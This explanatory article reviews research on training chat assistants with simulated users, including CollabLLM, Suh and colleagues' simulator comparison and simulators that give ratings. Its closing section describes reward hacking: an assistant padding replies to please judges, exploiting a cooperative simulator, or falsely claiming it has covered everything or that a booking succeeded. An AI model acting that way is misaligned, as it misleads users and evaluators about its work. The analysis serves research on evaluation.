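The researchers trained Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, Llama-3.1-8B, to help with documents, code and maths. They compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions. On average, training improved task performance by 18.5% and interactivity by 46.3% in relative terms. The share of programs that passed their tests rose from 11.0% to 13.0%, and the share of correct maths answers from 12.5% to 16.5%. The large gain in interactivity is less surprising because the training reward included it.

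The model also asked for clarification more often on questions about short stories, which it hadn't trained on. It did so for 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model. But it also asked for clarification more often when it didn't need to, answering only 72% of the clear questions directly, compared with 90% for the original model.

Wu and colleagues then recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants: the original model, the prompted one or CollabLLM. Participants noted ideas beforehand, exchanged at least eight messages with the assistant, and gave ratings from 1 to 10. The paper reports that CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. It cut time by 15.6% compared with the prompted model, which some people found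 repetitive. Ratings of the finished documents were high for every assistant, but 57% of CollabLLM's users gave theirs a 9 or 10, compared with 39% for the original model.

This is evidence that training an assistant with a role-played user can help real people, at least with writing. But the study compared trained and untrained assistants and didn't vary the simulator, so we can't tell whether a more realistic simulator would have worked better.

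### Changing only the simulator

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this directly. They started every assistant from the same 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and kept the judges, scoring instructions and training algorithm the same. They changed only the simulator:

- A *role-played user* is a language model with instructions to act as a person who has a particular goal. Its prompt came from CollabLLM's authors.
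- A second version starts with a real person's opening message, and the model writes the rest.
- A third version adds a random persona, such as an impatient user, one who makes typing errors, or one who asks for things the assistant can't do.
- The *fine-tuned simulator* learned from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. It also starts with a real opening message.

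All four used the same 14-billion-parameter model. The researchers made the fine-tuned simulator by training the model to predict what the human would write next, given a summary of the person's goal and the conversation so far. This is behaviour cloning from about 269,000 recorded conversations. The simulator also learned when people stop, whereas the role-played users almost never ended a conversation. It sometimes repeated its previous message, getting stuck as Carroll and colleagues' cloned cooks did. When this happened, the researchers sampled another message with more randomness.

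Each practice conversation lasted at most five turns. Two language models read the user's goal and the whole conversation, then scored the conversation from 0 to 10 for helpfulness. The assistant had five conversations from each starting point, and training favoured its behaviour in the ones that scored above the average for those five. One training run used about 100,000 simulated conversations.

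The researchers then asked 283 people to write with two assistants side by side. At every turn, participants chose the reply they preferred, and both assistants continued from it. At least 90 participants compared each pair of assistants, and each participant made at least five choices.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-played user, against initial assistant | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
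| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against initial assistant | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against trained with role-played user | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

A 58.1% win rate corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of 0.33, so the benefit was real but modest. People often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as more natural and more aware of the context, although some found its replies too long or too literary. The interval for the role-played user is consistent with no effect, but also with a win rate of nearly 55%.

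### Results on real requests

Recruiting people is expensive, so Suh and colleagues ran most of their comparisons on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult WildChat requests kept out of training. The assistant reads a real conversation and writes the next reply. Three commercial language models that were not used as judges in training then vote on whether the reply satisfies each item on a checklist written for that request.

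| What the assistant trained with | Checklist items satisfied | Win rate over initial assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further (initial assistant) | 51.1% | – |
| Role-played user | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-played user, real opening message | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-played user, real opening message and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Real conversations, without a simulator | 61.0% | 67.9% |

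Each step towards realism helped, with personas closing part of the gap between role-playing and fine-tuning. The order was the same in a repeat of the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant. The fine-tuned simulator's advantage over the basic role-played user was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points, and wasn't significant in maths or coding. The human study covered only writing, so its 58% may be close to the best case.

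The last row of the table complicates the case for simulators. That assistant was trained without one. It wrote single replies to real WildChat conversations, and the same judges scored each reply. It did as well on WildBench as the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, winning 49.3% of direct comparisons. Suh and colleagues point out that WildBench favours this method, because it also tests a single reply to a real conversation and can't give credit for a good question asked earlier. In simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored higher, but only by about 1 to 2 points out of 100. The human study didn't include the assistant trained without a simulator, so we don't know which of the two assistants people would prefer.

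Larger models made better fine-tuned simulators. Assistants satisfied 60.7% of checklist items after training with a 7-billion-parameter simulator, 61.5% with 14 billion and 64.8% with 32 billion. The larger simulators also predicted real users' messages more accurately.

Suh and colleagues report no significant gain from larger role-playing models. With personas, newer models of 14 and 32 billion parameters gave 57.5% and 59.2%, compared with 57.7% for the original. In direct comparisons, however, the assistant trained with the 32-billion-parameter model beat the one trained with the newer 14-billion-parameter model 53.3% of the time (±2.7 points, which just excludes 50%). So there may be a small gain, but the largest role-playing model still produced a weaker assistant than the original fine-tuned simulator did. A more capable model may write better messages that are no more like a typical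 user's.

### Unfamiliar simulated users

In Overcooked, self-play agents did well with copies of themselves and badly with other partners. To look for the same problem in chat, Suh and colleagues tested each assistant with simulators it hadn't trained with. No assistant had trained with one of these, a second fine-tuned simulator that had learned from later WildChat conversations, mostly with newer versions of ChatGPT. The table gives the judges' scores, converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

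| What the assistant trained with | Score with role-played user | Score with fine-tuned simulator | Score with second fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further (initial assistant) | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Role-played user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Role-played user, real opening message and personas | 87.6 | 80.3 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 |
| Real conversations, without a simulator | 87.8 | 80.9 | 80.9 |

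The four trained assistants scored within about one point of each other when tested with the role-played user, but their scores ranged from 73.0 to 82.8 with the second fine-tuned simulator. A team that trained and tested with the same role-played user would therefore see an excellent result and miss most of the difference between assistants. When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, the assistant trained with a role-played user and real opening messages fell further behind at later turns, probably because its training never included such awkward follow-ups.

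These scores probably overstate the benefits of training, because they come from the same judges that supplied the training reward. With the second fine-tuned simulator, training with the role-played user raised the score by 12 points over the initial assistant. On WildBench, with different judges, the gain was 2.5 percentage points, and real people showed no clear preference. The tasks also differed, so we can't attribute the whole difference in results to the judges.

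### Why the two human studies disagree

Wu and colleagues found that training with a role-played user helped people write, while Suh and colleagues found no clear benefit. Both studies used blog posts, creative writing and personal statements, and Suh and colleagues largely followed Wu's protocol. But the studies differed in several ways that could explain the conflicting results.

CollabLLM started from an 8-billion-parameter model, which may be better than a 3-billion-parameter one at using a user's answers. GPT-4o, a larger and much stronger OpenAI model, also played the assistant in the conversations that made up CollabLLM's initial training data, so some of the improvement could come from imitating GPT-4o's replies. Suh and colleagues' assistants learned only from their own attempts.

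The rewards also differed. CollabLLM's included task success, a length penalty and an interactivity score, so it directly encouraged short conversations with useful questions. Suh and colleagues rewarded only helpfulness, as scored by a judge with instructions adapted from CollabLLM. In CollabLLM's tests, rewarding the helpfulness of each reply worked less well than the full reward, but Suh and colleagues scored whole conversations rather than individual replies.

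CollabLLM's training also matched the test more closely. It included a document-writing task, and the simulated user could see the finished article that served as its goal. The other assistants trained on every kind of WildChat request, with simulated users that had only a short summary of the goal.

How people gave feedback may matter most for assistants that ask questions. CollabLLM's users worked with one assistant throughout and rated the whole experience. Suh and colleagues' participants compared two replies at every turn and, like InstructGPT's labellers, may have preferred a draft to a question. The assistant that asked would then have got no credit for its question, because both assistants continued from the draft. This would put an assistant at a disadvantage if its strategy takes several turns to help.

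Nobody has yet separated these explanations. Training CollabLLM with the fine-tuned simulator, and testing it on people with both protocols, would show how much each difference matters. For now, Suh and colleagues' result is the better evidence on the choice of simulator because they changed only the simulator. CollabLLM shows that a role-played user can be part of a successful training method. Both studies used models much smaller than the leading commercial assistants, and a stronger assistant might need less practice at asking questions or be better at exploiting a poor simulator.

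### Simulated users that give ratings

A simulated user could also report how satisfied it is, which would make a separate judge unnecessary. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) trains simulators to write a short evaluation, hidden from the assistant, before each new message. The evaluation contains the simulated user's thoughts, whether the assistant followed the instructions, a rating from 1 to 5, a reaction (critique, praise or neutral) and, where relevant, a few words of feedback.

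WildChat doesn't record what users were thinking, so the researchers had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro infer the user's evaluation of each turn from the conversation and their next message. It classed 14% of reactions as critiques, 1% as praise and 85% as neutral. But a user who moves on to another topic may be satisfied or may have given up.

The researchers checked the simulators' ratings against real ones from 909 conversations in which people had rated an assistant's help with maths or documents. They averaged each simulator's ratings over each conversation and measured the rank correlation between those averages and the people's own ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean that both ranked the conversations in the same order, and 0 would mean no relationship between the rankings.

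| Simulator size | Role-played user | Simulator trained to evaluate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 12 billion parameters | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 27 billion parameters | 0.34 | 0.38 |

The difference was statistically significant for the two smaller sizes but not for the largest. A correlation of 0.4 leaves most of the variation in people's ratings unexplained, and making the trained simulator larger didn't help. The simulators also criticised the assistant too rarely. With 4 billion parameters, the trained simulator did so in only 55% of the cases where a real user had, according to Gemini's labels. The figure was 59% for an ordinary fine-tuned simulator and 42% for a role-played user.

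Naous and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant with the 4-billion-parameter simulators, using either the simulator's own ratings or a separate 14-billion-parameter judge as the reward:

| Simulator | Source of reward | WildBench checklist items satisfied | Computation ($10^{19}$ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial assistant) | – | 28.8% | – |
| Role-played user | Separate judge | 39.8% | 5.26 |
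| Role-played user | Its own ratings | 40.5% | 2.10 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | Separate judge | 40.6% | 5.29 |
| Simulator trained to evaluate | Separate judge | 41.1% | 5.48 |
| Simulator trained to evaluate | Its own ratings | 41.4% | 2.45 |

Removing the judge cut the computation by more than half without reducing the score. That saving is the clearest result, because the trained assistants all scored within 1.7 percentage points of one another. The reported standard deviations, of up to 1 point, cover only repeated sampling from each finished model, so training the same assistant again might change the ranking. The researchers didn't test any of these assistants with people.

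They describe their findings as consistent with those of Suh and colleagues, but the benefit of a realistic simulator was much smaller. With a separate judge, the fine-tuned simulator beat the role-played user by 0.8 points. The gap was 5.1 points in Suh and colleagues' closest comparison, which also used a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant and real opening messages. The role-played user also produced a large improvement here, from 28.8% to 39.8%. One possible reason for the smaller gap is that these practice conversations had at most three turns instead of five, so the simulators had less room to drift from real behaviour. The simulators were also smaller, and the judge scored each turn instead of the whole conversation.

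The quality of the judge made more difference than the choice of simulator. With a 3-billion-parameter judge instead of the 14-billion-parameter one, the assistant trained with the role-played user satisfied only 32.5% of checklist items, and the one trained with the evaluating simulator satisfied 34.8%.

### How an assistant can exploit a simulator or judge

Language models used as judges have known biases, including a preference for long answers and for text like their own. An assistant trained against such a judge can raise its score by writing more, just as a policy can exploit a reward model. This can happen even when the judge is given the user's goal.

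Suh and colleagues averaged the scores of two judge models during training and used three different judges for evaluation on WildBench. Averaging makes it harder for the assistant to exploit one model's quirks, and changing the judges makes it easier to notice if it has. But separate judges can share a bias, such as one toward confident or elaborate prose, so the human study was the more important check.

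An assistant can also score well by exploiting flaws in the simulator. A role-played user tends to be cooperative and predictable, so the assistant can learn a routine that works on that user but fails with people who ignore questions or lose patience. A simulator fine-tuned on real messages has learned how people respond to ChatGPT, but as training changes the assistant, the conversations may become unlike any in those records. The simulator's replies can then become unrealistic, and training will favour whatever the assistant did to get easy replies.

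Suppose an assistant starts ending its replies with "I have now covered everything you asked for." A simulator that has rarely seen such a sentence might treat the claim as true and end the conversation, whereas a real person would look for what was missing. A separate judge that checks the reply against the user's goal might catch the problem, but a simulator that treated the claim as true and also supplied the reward would not. Using one model as both user and judge saves computation but removes a possible check on its mistakes.

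Realistic ratings can be a poor reward even when they predict people's opinions correctly. Naous and colleagues told Gemini to base its evaluations on what a user could notice at a glance, such as formatting or a missing part of the answer, and not on facts the user couldn't verify. This makes sense for predicting satisfaction, but an accurate simulation of a user who can't see that a booking has failed, as in Williams and colleagues' experiments, would reward the assistant for claiming success.

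Testing an assistant with several simulators, including one not used in training, can reveal habits that work on only one of them. To keep the simulator closer to real conversations during training, Suh and colleagues propose starting partway through a real conversation and simulating only a few turns. This gives errors less time to build up, but it also misses benefits that appear later. For example, if the answer to a question becomes useful only at the fourth turn, training with two simulated turns won't capture the benefit of asking it.

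Suh and colleagues also suggest building simulators that estimate their own uncertainty, and retraining the simulator on new conversations between people and the improved assistant. Anthropic and DeepMind similarly updated their reward models with fresh labels between rounds of training. Collecting new human data brings back some of the cost that simulation was supposed to avoid, so they suggest doing it only occasionally and using simulated conversations in between.
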